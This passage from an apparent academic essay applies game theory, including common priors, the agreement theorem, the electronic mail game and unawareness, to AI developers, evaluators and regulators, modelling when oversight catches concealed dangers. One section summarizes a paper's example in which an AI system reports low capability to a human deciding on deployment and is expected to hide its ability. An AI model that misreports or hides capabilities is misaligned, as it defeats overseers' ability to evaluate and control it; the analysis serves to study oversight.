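The economist Faruk Gul criticized step 3. His *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, published in 1998, distinguishes two ways to read a model with types. On one reading, the model describes a real history in which the players started with the prior and then each learned something. The prior would then include probabilities for each player's own later choices, which Gul found problematic. He also thought this reading had little to do with Bayesian theory.

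On the other reading, the model is only a compact way to write down the belief hierarchies the players have now. The earlier stage then never happened, and Gul argued that assumptions about it have no meaning. This reading fits AI companies better, because there was never a time when Anthropic and OpenAI had identical information.

Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, since axiomatic arguments often depend on artificial situations that never existed. He also proved that players must have a common prior if players with the same information always have the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Hédoin considers this circular because the first condition restates the common-prior assumption. The criticism seems right. Aumann's first condition excludes a developer and an evaluator that start from different probabilities, and he gives no independent reason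 to exclude them.

Gul's question about meaning has a better answer that does not involve an earlier stage. It grew out of a theorem Aumann had proved two decades before.

### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have a common prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. In his example, two people start by thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each privately sees one toss. The one who saw heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who saw tails puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

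In the proof, if it is common knowledge that the developer's probability of danger is q, then that probability is q in every situation that the developer and evaluator's common knowledge leaves open. The average over those situations is therefore also q. The same reasoning applies to the evaluator's probability, over the same situations and with the same prior. Because danger has only one average probability over those situations under that prior, the two probabilities must be equal.

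It isn't enough for each person to know the other's number. In the following case, which takes its figures from another of Aumann's examples, four situations are equally likely, and neither the developer nor the evaluator can fully tell them apart.

| Situation | Model | Developer cannot tell it from | Evaluator cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dangerous | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | safe | 1 | 1 and 3 |
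| 3 | safe | 4 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | dangerous | 3 | none |

Suppose the true situation is 1. The developer puts the probability of danger at 1/2 and the evaluator puts it at 1/3, and each can work out the other's probability. But the evaluator thinks they might be in situation 3. In that case the developer would think they might be in situation 4, where the evaluator would be certain of danger. The evaluator's probability is therefore not common knowledge.

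Now suppose they talk:

1. The developer announces 1/2. This reveals nothing, because it would say 1/2 in any of the four situations.
2. The evaluator announces 1/3, which rules out situation 4 for everybody.
3. The developer announces 1/2 again. In situation 3 it would now have known that the model was safe and said 0, so the evaluator can rule out situation 3.
4. The evaluator moves to 1/2, and they agree.

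The developer never changed its number, and that was itself evidence. Aumann's theorem implies that exchanges like this one continue until the two numbers are equal. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that most intellectuals regard disagreement as perfectly rational and are surprised that theory often implies otherwise. He points out that this conclusion depends heavily on the common prior.

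### Bets that both sides would take

If two people agree to disagree about an event, they don't have a common prior. But they may lack one even if there is no event they agree to disagree about. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, illustrate this with an example of Gul's, retold here with a developer and an evaluator.

The developer knows whether its model is dangerous. The evaluator doesn't know, and puts the probability of danger at either 40% or 50%. The developer thinks these two kinds of evaluator are equally likely, whether its model is dangerous or safe. All of this is common knowledge. No event has a probability that is common knowledge for both of them and on which they differ, so Aumann's theorem finds nothing wrong. Consider, however, a contract that pays the following amounts:

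| | Evaluator at 40% | Evaluator at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | $0 | $22 |
| Safe model | $20 | $2 |

The developer expects $11 from the contract whether its model is dangerous or safe. An evaluator at 40% expects 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20, or $12. An evaluator at 50% expects 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 2, which is also $12. Both would therefore be happy for the evaluator to buy the contract from the developer for $11.50, and each knows that the other would be. A broker could buy it from the developer at $11.25, sell it to the evaluator at $11.75 and keep 50 cents without any risk.

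This happens because the developer and the evaluator disagree about what the evaluator's type indicates about the model. If each kind of evaluator were as common for dangerous models as for safe ones, an evaluator's type would contain no information about the model, and both kinds should give the same estimate.

In the 1990s, Stephen Morris, Dov Samet, Yossi Feinberg, and Bonanno and Nehring found that a finite type space has a common prior if and only if there is no bet from which every type of every player expects to gain (as stated in Lehrer and Samet, 2014, *Belief consistency and trade consistency*). Feinberg extended this result to some infinite type spaces, but the result fails in others.

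The better answer to Gul is that a common prior between two players means they have no commonly known disagreement about any probability or expected value, which can be checked from their present beliefs without imagining an earlier stage. Bonanno and Nehring acknowledge that this interpretation is less natural for three or more players, because the bets then involve a different quantity for each player. A market with many laboratories, evaluators and regulators would be such a case.

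In financial markets, people often trade because they disagree about what an asset will earn. If they had a common prior, one side's willingness to sell should make the other side reluctant to buy. Hédoin counts the amount of actual trading as evidence against the common-prior assumption. This evidence is only suggestive, because some people trade for other reasons, such as needing cash.

### How rare common priors are

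In the earlier two-by-two tables, beliefs formed separately would fit a common prior only by luck. Nyarko (2010), in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, proved the general result that beliefs fitting a common prior have measure zero within the set of all possible beliefs, just as a surface has no volume.

The gap also widens as the number of players grows. With two players and two types each, the players' beliefs contain four free numbers and a common prior contains three. With four developers, an evaluator and a regulator, each with two types, the beliefs contain 372 free numbers and a common prior contains only 63. Nyarko shows that the ratio of free numbers in a common prior to those in the beliefs tends to zero as players are added.

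Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, found that how often a common prior exists depends on what the players know. Suppose everyone knows that a weak evaluator never gets a dangerous model. That leaves three combinations of model and evaluator, and only two types are unsure of anything: a developer with a safe model, who doesn't know whether the evaluator is weak or strong, and a strong evaluator, who doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. Whatever probabilities these two hold, some common prior fits them, as long as none is 0 or 100%. The developer's belief fixes the ratio between the prior probabilities of safe-weak and safe-strong, and the evaluator's fixes the ratio between those of safe-strong and dangerous-strong. No other belief constrains the prior, so both ratios can always be satisfied.

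Hellman and Samet call knowledge like this "tight", meaning that any extra information for any player would create new common knowledge. For instance, if the developer with a safe model learned that it faced a weak evaluator, it would become common knowledge between them that the model is safe. In a finite model with tight knowledge, the players' beliefs always fit a common prior if each player gives some probability to every state they can't rule out. If knowledge isn't tight, hardly any such beliefs fit one. Type spaces that allow every combination of types, as Harsanyi's do, are tight only if they are trivial.

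These results make a common prior look like a remarkable coincidence. Lipman's makes it look almost harmless. He proved that as long as the players' priors have the same support, one can find a common prior that reproduces all their beliefs, their beliefs about beliefs, and so on up to any finite level. Suppose that an evaluator puts the probability of danger at 2/3, the developer puts it at 1/3, and they differ only in their priors. One can imitate this with eight equally likely situations, dangerous in D1 to D4 and safe in S1 to S4. Neither side can distinguish between the situations within a group:

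| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | D1, D2, S1 | D3, D4, S2 | S3, S4 |
| Developer | D1, S1, S2 | D2, S3, S4 | D3, D4 |

If the truth is D1, the evaluator's probability is 2/3, the developer's is 1/3, and each is certain of the other's number. Their answers to a questionnaire about these beliefs would be the same if their priors really differed. The two cases differ only at the next level of belief. In the imitation, the evaluator thinks the truth might be D2, in which case the developer would think it likely that the evaluator knew the model was safe. The imitation can be made to match more levels by doubling the number of situations for each one.

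Nyarko's and Lipman's results are compatible because Nyarko keeps the list of types fixed and asks how many beliefs fit a common prior, while Lipman can introduce new types. Similarly, a number chosen at random is almost certainly not a fraction, but there is a fraction as close to it as one likes. Lipman has reservations about this notion of closeness, since players whose beliefs match to a very high level can still act differently. For instance, they may accept a bet that they would refuse if the gains to both sides were common knowledge.

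A conversation can distinguish different priors from a common-prior imitation even when a questionnaire cannot. If the evaluator and the developer really have different priors and know it, they can keep announcing 2/3 and 1/3 forever. In the imitation, the evaluator's announcement of 2/3 rules out S3 and S4. The developer's reply of 1/3 then rules out D2, D3 and D4. The evaluator moves to 1/2, and the developer follows. A larger imitation takes longer to reach agreement, so no conversation of fixed length could refute every possible common prior. But if a long, honest conversation changes nobody's mind, only very contrived common priors remain possible.

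### Forecasters who argued and still disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute has run something close to this experiment twice. In a 2022 tournament, it asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, about the risk of human extinction. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), the experts put the chance that AI would cause it by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Extensive discussion did little to narrow the gap.

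To find the reasons, the institute had 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spend many hours on each other's arguments in April and May 2023. All the concerned participants were domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) gives the concerned group's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20%, and the sceptics' as 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

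80,000 Hours reports that both sides put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, and that even the sceptics saw a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes over a thousand years. Dylan Matthews, who covered the project for Vox, concluded that the disagreement did not come from unequal access to information or from never having heard the other side. If it had, so much new information and argument should have moved people much further.

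Harsanyi argued that rational people with nearly the same information should have nearly the same probabilities, so the two groups' disagreement looks like good evidence that they had different priors. But Aumann's theorem applies only if the forecasts were common knowledge. He took this to require that people tell each other their probabilities and trust each other, and either condition could have failed here.

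The participants had to be candid. If a sceptic thinks that an expert exaggerates to draw attention to the problem, the sceptic shouldn't assume that the expert's forecast of 20% is what the expert believes. The expert may suspect the sceptic of defending a reputation for caution. The usual remedy is to pay people for accuracy, but no one can check a forecast about 2100 in time to do that.

They also had to understand each other. Aumann extended his coin example to show that the same probability can rest on different amounts of evidence. Someone who has seen three heads and one tail gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, as does someone who has seen a single head, but the first person has more evidence and should change their estimate less when they learn something new. Two forecasters who compare only their numbers may each give the other too little weight. They may also mean different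 things by "catastrophe", or think that the other side reasons badly. Aumann accepted that people who respect each other do disagree, but he thought this was inconclusive evidence against common priors, because even someone who admires a colleague's judgement may think it has a systematic bias.

Neither study can exclude these explanations. Still, participants in the 2023 project explained their reasons at length instead of just exchanging numbers, which should have removed many of the misunderstandings. A common prior of Lipman's kind is also hard to construct for them, because it would require each side to suspect, at some remote level, that the other had decisive private evidence about the year 2100. Different priors are the simpler explanation. The size of the gap is weaker evidence, since the institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly.

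The track record has not yet shown which side's prior was better. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term predictions from 2022 and found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

Developers and evaluators usually disagree about models that already exist, so evidence reaches them much sooner. Even so, METR and Anthropic did not fully agree on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement could come from different priors, from what METR had learned at other companies, or from different readings of the threshold, and an outsider can't tell these explanations apart.

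### The inspection game with different priors

Bayesian Nash equilibrium doesn't require a common prior, because each type can choose its best action using its own probabilities. The inspection example therefore still has an equilibrium when the two sides start from different priors, but it can be very different from the one under a common prior.

In the original version, 30% of models are dangerous and half of evaluators are strong. A strong evaluator inspects a safety claim only if it thinks the probability of danger is at least 1/9. A developer with a dangerous model conceals the danger only if it expects to be caught at most 20% of the time. The version here keeps all of this and assumes that each side knows what the other believes, even where they disagree.

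If the evaluator believes that only 5% of models are dangerous, it never inspects. Even if every developer with a dangerous model lied, a strong evaluator would expect a payoff of 0.05 × 9 − 1, or −0.55, from inspecting. Developers know this, so they conceal every dangerous model. At the true figure of 30%, the expected payoff from inspecting would have been 1.7.

Suppose instead that the evaluator has the right figure, but the developer thinks only 10% of evaluators are strong. The developer then expects to get caught at most 9% of the time, so it always conceals. Strong evaluators respond by inspecting every claim. Because half of evaluators are strong, the developer actually gets caught 45% of the time. It expected a payoff of at least 0.55 from concealing and gets −1.25 on average.

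| Mistaken belief | Dangerous models with a false claim | False claims caught | Dangerous models passing as safe, out of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 20% | 7% |
| Evaluator thinks 5% of models are dangerous | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Evaluator thinks 60% of models are dangerous | 8% | 20% | 2% |
| Developer thinks 10% of evaluators are strong | 100% | 45% | 16.5% |

The third row shows that a wrong prior can also do good in this game. An evaluator that exaggerates the danger is willing to inspect even when developers lie much less often, so developers lie less. The table also gives some support to the economists who worry that a modeller who can choose priors freely can prove anything, because changing one number moves the share of dangerous models that pass as safe from 2% to 30%.

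Beliefs about the other side's beliefs matter too. Suppose the developer still thinks 10% of evaluators are strong, but the evaluators assume the developer shares their estimate of 50%. Strong evaluators would then inspect only 44% of claims, as in the original equilibrium, and catch 20% of lies instead of 45%. About 24% of all models would be dangerous and pass as safe.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily experience corrects them. A developer that expects to be caught 9% of the time but is caught almost half the time has reason to revise its view of evaluators after a few launches. An evaluator that never inspects detects no false claims, so it would keep its 5% estimate until a model it had accepted caused visible harm.

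## Whether equilibrium describes how these players behave

In the equilibria with different priors, developers and evaluators could be wrong about how many models are dangerous or how many evaluators are strong, but they still knew each other's plans. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) defines a Nash equilibrium as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about how the others play, and those beliefs are correct. With hidden types, a player needs correct beliefs about what every type of every other player would do.

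Equilibrium is a demanding assumption in the inspection game because each side must accurately predict the other's behavior, and neither can look up the rates. In equilibrium, developers with dangerous models lie 29% of the time and strong evaluators inspect 44% of safety claims. An evaluator that estimated the rate of lying at 35% would inspect every claim, and one that estimated it at 25% would inspect none.

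Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, who have studied how people might learn to play such games, think players' ability to work out an equilibrium by reasoning is a weak justification for assuming one, because the calculation is hard and requires a lot of information. It is also unclear how reasoning would select one equilibrium when there are several. In the release game between cautious laboratories, A might expect the equilibrium in which they test longer, and B the one in which everyone releases. A would then test while B released, and A would get nothing.

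### Equilibrium without a common prior

The inspection game still had an equilibrium when the two sides started from different priors. The same is true of any game with finitely many players, types and actions, though the players may have to randomise.

Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, extend this to infinitely many types under a condition they call absolute continuity of beliefs. The condition requires a benchmark distribution in which all types and unknown facts are independent, and which gives positive probability to every event that any player does. No player has to believe the benchmark, and with finitely many types, one that makes every combination equally likely is enough. Under this condition, an equilibrium exists whenever each type's payoffs are bounded and vary continuously with the players'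 actions. They also prove existence for some games in which a small change of action can make payoffs jump.

Their proof moves the differences in belief into the payoffs. If an evaluator thinks 5% of models are dangerous and the benchmark probability is 50%, the proof multiplies the evaluator's payoffs by 0.1 when the model is dangerous and by 1.9 when it is safe. An evaluator with these new payoffs and a belief of 50% makes the same choices as the original one. Once every player's payoffs are adjusted this way, all the players share the benchmark as an artificial common prior, and the standard existence theorems apply.

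The condition fails if two laboratories see the exact value of the same continuous quantity, such as a model's power consumption. Each type is then certain of a single value, and no distribution can give positive probability to every point on a continuous scale. Rounding the figure to a finite list of values removes the problem. Kojevnikov and Song also cite a game with finitely many actions that has no equilibrium when the players can have any type in the universal type space.

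An equilibrium can exist and still include strange behaviour. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives an example in which an AI system reports its capability to a human, who decides whether to deploy it. The system is highly capable with probability 10%. The human can see the system's capability and wants to deploy it only if it reports that capability honestly. The system wants to be deployed, and it mistakenly believes that the human cannot see its capability, wants to keep highly capable systems out of use, and shares its view of the situation.

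In one equilibrium, the AI system always reports low capability and the human deploys it only when that report is true. The equilibrium must also specify what the human would do in the game the AI system imagines, and there the human acts at random. This doesn't lower the real human's payoff, because the real human knows that game is imaginary. But the AI system then expects random behaviour from someone who, given what the AI system believes, would do best to deploy it every time.

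This equilibrium requires only the players' actual types to choose their best actions. Harsanyi's definition requires this of every type, so it would exclude the random human. Foxabbott and colleagues prefer to give each belief hierarchy a finite depth. They fix the other players' behaviour at the deepest level, find the best response to it, then the best response to that, and so on up to the real players. Foxabbott and colleagues would expect a highly capable system to hide its ability and the human to refuse to deploy it.

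### What players must observe to learn

Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, treat equilibrium as something players might reach through experience. The players repeat a game many times, and chance draws new types each round from a fixed distribution that nobody knows at first. If their behaviour settles down, the result is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each type does what is best given its beliefs. Those beliefs correctly predict everything the player observes but may be wrong about what the player does not observe.

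The evaluator that never inspects because it thinks 5% of models are dangerous is in such an equilibrium, since it correctly expects every developer to claim that its model is safe.

Whether learning leads to a Bayesian Nash equilibrium depends on what players observe after each round:

- If they observe everyone's types and actions, their beliefs become correct and they play a Bayesian Nash equilibrium with a correct common prior.
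- If they observe only actions, they still play such an equilibrium, provided that each player's payoff depends on nobody's type but its own.
- If they observe only actions and their payoffs do depend on other players' types, they can settle on behaviour that is not an equilibrium.
- If they observe nothing, learning excludes only strategies that no belief could justify.

Evaluators and regulators are in the third position, because what they gain from accepting a model depends on whether it is dangerous. An example from Dekel and colleagues, retold here with a regulator, shows what can go wrong. The regulator must choose between two rules: treat detailed safety reports as a sign of a safe model and brief ones as a sign of a dangerous model, or the reverse. Two thirds of models are safe. Developers with safe models always write detailed reports and the others always write brief ones, so the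 first rule would always be right.

The regulator has the correct figure for how common dangerous models are, but it wrongly believes that developers with dangerous models always write detailed reports, while those with safe models do so half the time. If that were true, detailed reports would make up two thirds of the total, with one third coming from dangerous models and one third from safe ones. This matches what the regulator sees. The second rule would then also be right two thirds of the time, so the regulator adopts it and misjudges every model. It has no reason to change its mind unless it learns which models were dangerous or how well its decisions turned out.

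The same analysis casts doubt on equilibria in which players have different priors. In an earlier example, the developer knew that strong evaluators inspect every claim but thought that only 10% of evaluators were strong, when half were. To learn from experience what strong evaluators do, the developer would have to see which evaluators were strong, and it would then notice that half were. Dekel and colleagues argue that players with good enough evidence to learn each other's plans will usually learn the distribution of types as well. They conclude that equilibrium is hard to justify when players have different priors, but not that players always share one.

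Learning is also harder for a player whose type never changes. Suppose one type of developer gains from publishing its test results however the regulator reacts, while another gains only if the reaction is mild, which in fact it always is. If a developer's type changed from round to round, it would eventually publish, see the mild reaction and keep publishing. But a developer that is always the second type and expects a harsh reaction never publishes, so it never learns that the reaction would be mild.

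### A handful of laboratories

In a more recent model, from Tao and Xu's *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026), players start with different priors about the distribution of types. Before each round they update their beliefs, then they choose their actions, and afterwards everyone learns everyone's type. Over many rounds, their behaviour converges to the equilibrium they would play if they knew the true distribution, and Tao and Xu calculate how fast this happens.

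Their result explains less than it seems to, because the players know each other's priors and attitudes to risk and play an equilibrium in every round. They also know the general form of the distribution, which stays the same throughout. They learn how common each type is, but never have to learn each other's plans. Kim and Yannelis's *Learning in Bayesian Games by Bounded Rational Players I* gives some support on the question of plans by showing that players who choose only approximately best responses, and may even be irrational in some situations, can still reach an equilibrium through repetition.

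Developers and evaluators of frontier AI have few repetitions to learn from. Suppose that four developers release five models each in a year, that each model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and that everyone eventually learns which ones are. The share of dangerous models among the twenty would still be 20% or less, or 40% or more, nearly half the time. In the inspection game, developers with dangerous models would lie half the time if both sides believed the share was 20%, and 19% of the time if they believed it was 40%.

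People would usually learn much less than that. Evaluators in the inspection example expose one false claim for every 57 models, or about one every three years at twenty models a year. By then the models would be so different that the old rate might no longer apply. People might never learn about a dangerous capability that nobody has managed to elicit.

Both learning models also assume that players ignore how today's choices affect later rounds. This makes sense in a large population where the same two players rarely meet again. But Anthropic expects to deal with METR and OpenAI for years, so it has reason to consider what each of its choices will teach them.

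Embedded evaluators come closest to meeting the conditions for learning, because they see the types of several developers over successive models. But confidentiality agreements prevent them from sharing most of what they see with other developers, so an evaluator such as METR may learn how developers behave while the developers learn little about one another.

### The electronic mail game

Even players who have learned a great deal about each other can behave very differently from players with common knowledge. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with his electronic mail game. The version here uses numbers from Weinstein and Yildiz, with two laboratories as the players. Each can pause training or continue. If the risk from continuing is serious, the payoffs are:

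| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.6, 0 |
| A continues | 0, −0.6 | 0, 0 |

A laboratory gains by pausing only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to pause. If the risk is not serious, a laboratory that pauses gets −0.4 if the other also pauses and −1.4 if it pauses alone, so both continue.

The risk is serious with probability one half, and only A learns whether it is. If it is, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's, which confirms receipt. A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one-half probability of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each laboratory knows how many messages its own computer has sent.

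1. If A finds no serious risk, it continues.
2. Suppose B receives nothing. Either there is no serious risk, which had a probability of 1/2, or there is one and A's message got lost, which had a probability of 1/4. B therefore thinks it two thirds likely that there is no serious risk and A will continue, so B continues.
3. Suppose A has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either that message got lost (1/4) or B's confirmation did (1/8). A thinks it two thirds likely that B received nothing and will continue. A therefore continues too, although it knows that the risk is serious.
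4. Suppose B has received one message and heard nothing after confirming it. It is two thirds likely that its confirmation got lost, which leaves A in the position described in step 3. B continues.

The same argument holds for any number of messages. After a hundred messages, both laboratories know that the risk is serious, each knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but neither pauses. If the risk were common knowledge, pausing together would be an equilibrium.

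A more reliable network would not help. Even if only one message in a million got lost, a laboratory that received no reply would still think it slightly more likely that its own last message was lost than that the reply was. It would therefore put the chance that the other laboratory will pause at less than one half, below the 60% needed. A joint public announcement would avoid the problem, because each laboratory would see the other making it.

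The outcome also depends on a possibility that both laboratories may have ruled out. In a second version of the game, the case of no serious risk is replaced by one in which the danger is so great that A would pause even alone. A's payoff from pausing is then 1.2 if B also pauses and 0.2 if B does not. Everything else stays the same, and half of all messages still get lost. If B receives nothing, it now thinks there is a two-thirds chance that A is pausing, so it pauses. A also pauses if it hears nothing back, and both laboratories pause after any number of messages. After a hundred messages, the laboratories would give the same answers in both versions to questions about the risk, each other's beliefs about it, and so on for dozens of levels.

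### Choosing an outcome through remote beliefs

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, prove that the same thing can happen in a very wide class of games. Their theorem concerns rationalizable actions, meaning those that a player could justify without knowing the others' plans. With hidden types, the most permissive version of the idea is interim correlated rationalizability, which finds these actions by elimination:

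1. Start with every action of every type.
2. For each type, remove any action that is not a best response to any belief the type could hold about how the others will act. The belief must agree with what the type thinks about the facts and the other players' types.
3. Repeat, assuming that the other players use only the actions that remain, until there is nothing left to remove.

The method is called "interim" because each player reasons after learning its own type, and "correlated" because a player may believe that the others' actions are related to facts nobody knows. It doesn't require players to share a common prior or to have correct beliefs about each other's plans. Its predictions for each type depend only on that type's belief hierarchy.

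Weinstein and Yildiz prove that for any type in a finite type space and any of its rationalizable actions, there is another type, with almost the same beliefs up to any chosen level, for which that action is the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one after further small changes in belief. If a type has two rationalizable actions, a modeller who can measure its beliefs only to a finite level therefore cannot rule out that better measurements would show either one to be the only rationalizable action. So when an equilibrium concept excludes a rationalizable action, its prediction can fail because of beliefs that nobody could check.

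The theorem assumes that every action would be best under some possible payoffs, whatever the others did. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* objects that this makes the test unnecessarily demanding in many settings, because it drops all common knowledge about payoffs. The assumption seems fairly mild for the decision to pause, since it requires only that players can imagine one laboratory worried enough to pause even if no others did and another that would never pause.

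The result also concerns the beliefs players hold now. Weinstein and Yildiz's way of making both laboratories pause would fail if there had been an earlier stage with a known prior and the changes in belief had to be small from that standpoint too. But Anthropic and OpenAI never shared such a stage, so their present beliefs are the ones that matter. Repeating the game doesn't remove the problem either. Weinstein and Yildiz's *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* shows that in an infinitely repeated game, small changes in belief can make any feasible payoffs the only rationalizable ones, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself.

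### What the weaker concept still predicts

Interim correlated rationalizability sometimes leaves each player only one action. In the release game, a cautious laboratory tests longer only if it believes its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If 60% of laboratories are cautious, that likelihood can't exceed 60%, because the other 40% always release, so every laboratory releases. If 80% are cautious, testing longer and releasing are both rationalizable for a cautious laboratory.

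The table shows the share of all models that are dangerous and pass as safe in each of several versions of the inspection game, calculated with the same reasoning.

| Version of the inspection game | In equilibrium | With any rationalizable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7% | 0% to 30% |
| Penalty of 99 instead of 4 | 8.7% | 0% to 30% |
| Inspection cost of 0.5 instead of 1 | 3.3% | 0% to 30% |
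| Penalty of 1 | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Evaluator thinks 5% of models are dangerous | 30% | 30% |

In the original version, weak evaluators never inspect, because inspecting wouldn't be worthwhile even if every developer with a dangerous model lied. The elimination process doesn't determine whether strong evaluators inspect, which depends on how much lying they expect, or whether developers lie, which depends on how much inspection they expect.

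With a penalty of 1, lying is always the better choice for developers with dangerous models. Strong evaluators can work this out, so they inspect every claim. This prediction holds even if neither side has learned the other's plan, and small errors about what the players believe don't change it. The warning that a penalty can be too small to deter is therefore much safer than the claim that raising a large penalty achieves nothing. The case for cheaper inspections is also less certain, because the drop from 7% to 3.3% occurs only if the players move from one equilibrium to the other.

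### How people interpret silence

Unravelling, in which every developer but the worst publishes its safety score, requires regulators to be highly sceptical of developers that say nothing. To test this, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*) had people play a simple game in a laboratory. Senders had private information and could disclose it or keep quiet, and receivers then responded. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed.

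Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. But without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender stayed silent. The senders' beliefs were therefore about as accurate as equilibrium requires, while the receivers' were not.

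Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin had already proposed a model of this kind of mistake, called cursed equilibrium. A "cursed" player correctly predicts how often others take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on the others' types. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the size of the mistake. At χ = 0 players make no mistake, and the result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. At χ = 1 each player treats other players' actions as unrelated to what those players know.

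In the example with safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, suppose that developers with scores below t stay silent. Their average score is t/2. A cursed regulator instead estimates it as

χ × 50 + (1 − χ) × t/2.

A developer with a score of exactly t must be indifferent about publishing, so the estimate must equal t. This gives t = 100χ / (1 + χ).

| Regulator's error, χ | Scores that developers hide | Regulator's estimate for a silent developer | True average |
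|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | below 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.2 | below 17 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.5 | below 33 | 33 | 17 |
| 1 | below 50 | 50 | 25 |

These cut-offs also appeared in the example based on Dye's work, where some developers had no score to report. A regulator with χ = 0.2 behaves exactly like a fully rational one who thinks 20% of silent developers have nothing to disclose. An outsider who saw only which scores developers published could not tell whether the regulator was mistaken or was allowing for developers who had no score to report.

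METR and government testers examine developers professionally, so they may be more sceptical than the receivers in an experiment. But Jin and colleagues found the error when receivers did not get repeated feedback, and regulators often don't get it either. A regulator that reads a quarterly summary seldom learns what the developer left out.

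## Capabilities that one side has never thought of

A regulator that reads too little into a developer's silence still knows what the developer might be hiding, but sometimes a regulator doesn't know even that. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) mentions the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid a driveway where he wanted one. The possibility had never occurred to him, so he had not even judged it unlikely. Economists call this unawareness.

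### Unawareness and zero probability

An evaluator that assigns zero probability to a danger has thought about it. It will answer "zero" if asked, and it would sell insurance against the danger for a dollar. An unaware evaluator has never considered the danger, so it has no probability to report, and asking about the danger makes it aware.

Two medical examples from *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) show the difference between giving something zero probability and having no conception of it. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. The doctors knew about yellow fever and standing water but saw no link between them, which Karni and Vierø treat as giving the link zero probability. Europeans, by contrast, had no conception of syphilis before their voyages to the Americas.

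Li and Schipper designed an experiment around this distinction in *Disclosure under Unawareness*. A seller knows two facts about a good's quality and can disclose them to a buyer. In one version, the buyer is uncertain about the first fact and unaware that the second exists. In the other, the buyer knows that both exist but is uncertain of their values.

### Harsanyi's shared list

Harsanyi's model assumes that every player has thought of every strategy on its list. Every player also knows the common prior, so if some developers' types include a certain danger, every evaluator must have thought of that danger.

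Mertens and Zamir's universal type space can't represent a danger that only one side has thought of. Its belief hierarchies are about a set S of possible facts, which the modeller has to choose first. Every type has a belief about a danger if it is in S, and no type does if it isn't.

A modeller could assume that the unaware evaluator assigns the danger a probability of zero. This correctly predicts that the evaluator won't test for it. But no evidence can raise a probability of zero, whereas a person who hears about a new danger may start to worry about it at once.

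### Why one state space is not enough

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini asked whether any standard state space could represent unawareness. Such a space is a list of all the states the world might be in, and an event is a set of states. Let K(E) be the states in which an evaluator knows that E is true, and U(E) the states in which it is unaware of E. With ¬ for "not", they impose three conditions:

1. **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An evaluator that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
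2. **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. An evaluator never knows that it is unaware of E in particular, though it may know that it is unaware of something.
3. **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An evaluator that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Each condition seems reasonable, but together they leave almost no room for unawareness. Suppose the evaluator is unaware of E.

1. By AU introspection, it is unaware of the event U(E).
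2. By plausibility, it doesn't know that it doesn't know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, "the evaluator does not know U(E)" is true in every state.
4. There is therefore something true in every state that the evaluator does not know.

Standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every state, which implies that nobody can be unaware of anything. If we assume instead that anyone who knows a fact also knows whatever follows from it, an evaluator that is unaware of one thing knows nothing, because anything it knew would imply the fact in step 4. Dekel and colleagues also proved that if someone who is aware of a possibility knows trivial truths about it, an evaluator that is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

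The problem arises because the state space represents a statement only by the set of states in which it is true. "The model can hack into banks or it can't" is true in every state, and so is the same sentence about a danger the evaluator has never heard of. The state space therefore treats the two statements as one event, so if the evaluator doesn't know the second, it can't know the first either.

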